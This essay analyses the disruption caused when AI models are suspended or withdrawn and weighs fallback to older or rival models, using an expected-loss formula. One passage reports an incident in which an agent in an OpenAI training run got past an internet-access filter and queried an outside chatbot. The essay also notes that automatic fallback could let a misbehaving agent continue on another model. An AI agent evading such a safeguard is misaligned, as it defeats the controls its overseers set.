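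NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who thought the suspension had given Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. It also reports that OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners. This was much less disruptive than the suspension because nobody had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Restricting a model before release disrupts users less than withdrawing it afterwards for the same length of time.

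In September 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its own work without a government order. An agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

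The press understood this mainly as a pause in training, so OpenAI's researchers probably bore most of the disruption. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but customers apparently kept using the models already released. The broad definition of tool use made sense in an emergency, because OpenAI didn't yet know which tools were safe. But for a company whose business runs on agents, a model that can talk but can't use tools would be a poor replacement.

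### When an older model can take over

Fallback to an older model made the June suspension bearable for most users. It also works on a small scale, since Anthropic now sends requests that Fable 5's filter has blocked to Opus 4.8. Suppose the fallback provides a share $v$ of the original's value, and there is a probability $h$ that whatever stopped the original stops the fallback too. The share of the value that users can expect to lose is

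$$1-v(1-h).$$

An older model from the same company might have a $v$ of 90% and an $h$ of 30%, which gives an expected loss of 37%. A rival's model might have a $v$ of only 80%, because it suits the customer's software less well, but an $h$ of 5%. Its expected loss is 24%, which makes it the better backup. The law firm Steptoe drew a similar lesson from the suspension, advising firms not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

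Rival models may still share a dependency. IBTimes UK reports that during Microsoft's outage in November, the connectors linking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Microsoft 365 both had errors. A company whose assistant couldn't read email would not have fixed the problem by switching from one to the other.

The fallback may also have the fault that led to the shutdown. If officials were right to worry about what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, they had equal reason to worry about Opus 4.8. Shared faults are likely to be common, because companies build each model with much of the same data and many of the same methods as the one before. An older model is therefore a good replacement when the problem is the new one's greater ability, but not when it is a habit both learned.

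Capacity is another limit. If three companies share a market equally and one stops, the other two each have to handle 50% more work, and without spare chips they could slow down or fail as Microsoft's gateways did. A company that falls back on its own older model can run it on the chips the new model was using, unless the order applies to the data centre or the chips themselves. Buterin's hardware pause, for instance, would stop both models. An order to withdraw one model is therefore much less disruptive than an order to turn off the machines, even if both stop the same dangerous system.

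Older versions also need maintenance to be ready for use. Microsoft's ordinary tools couldn't quickly undo a change made in July because so much else had changed since then, so engineers had to write a new fix. An AI company that retires its old models to save money could have a similar problem. Sending a small share of its traffic to the fallback every day could show whether the fallback still works and roughly what users would lose.

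This preparation would be useful even if no shutdown order ever came. Financial Express cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. Haranas reports that drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March, and that customers had to move their work to other sites. Customers who had prepared for any of these events would also have been better prepared for the loss of Fable 5.

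Software that automatically moves work from a stopped model to another can also keep harmful work running. If an operator stops a model because an agent is misusing it, a fallback system might pass that agent to an older model and let it continue. A stop command should therefore specify whether it applies to the model or to the job. Users of a faulty model should move to the fallback, but a harmful job should be refused by every model that could take it over, so the companies running those models need to receive the command too.
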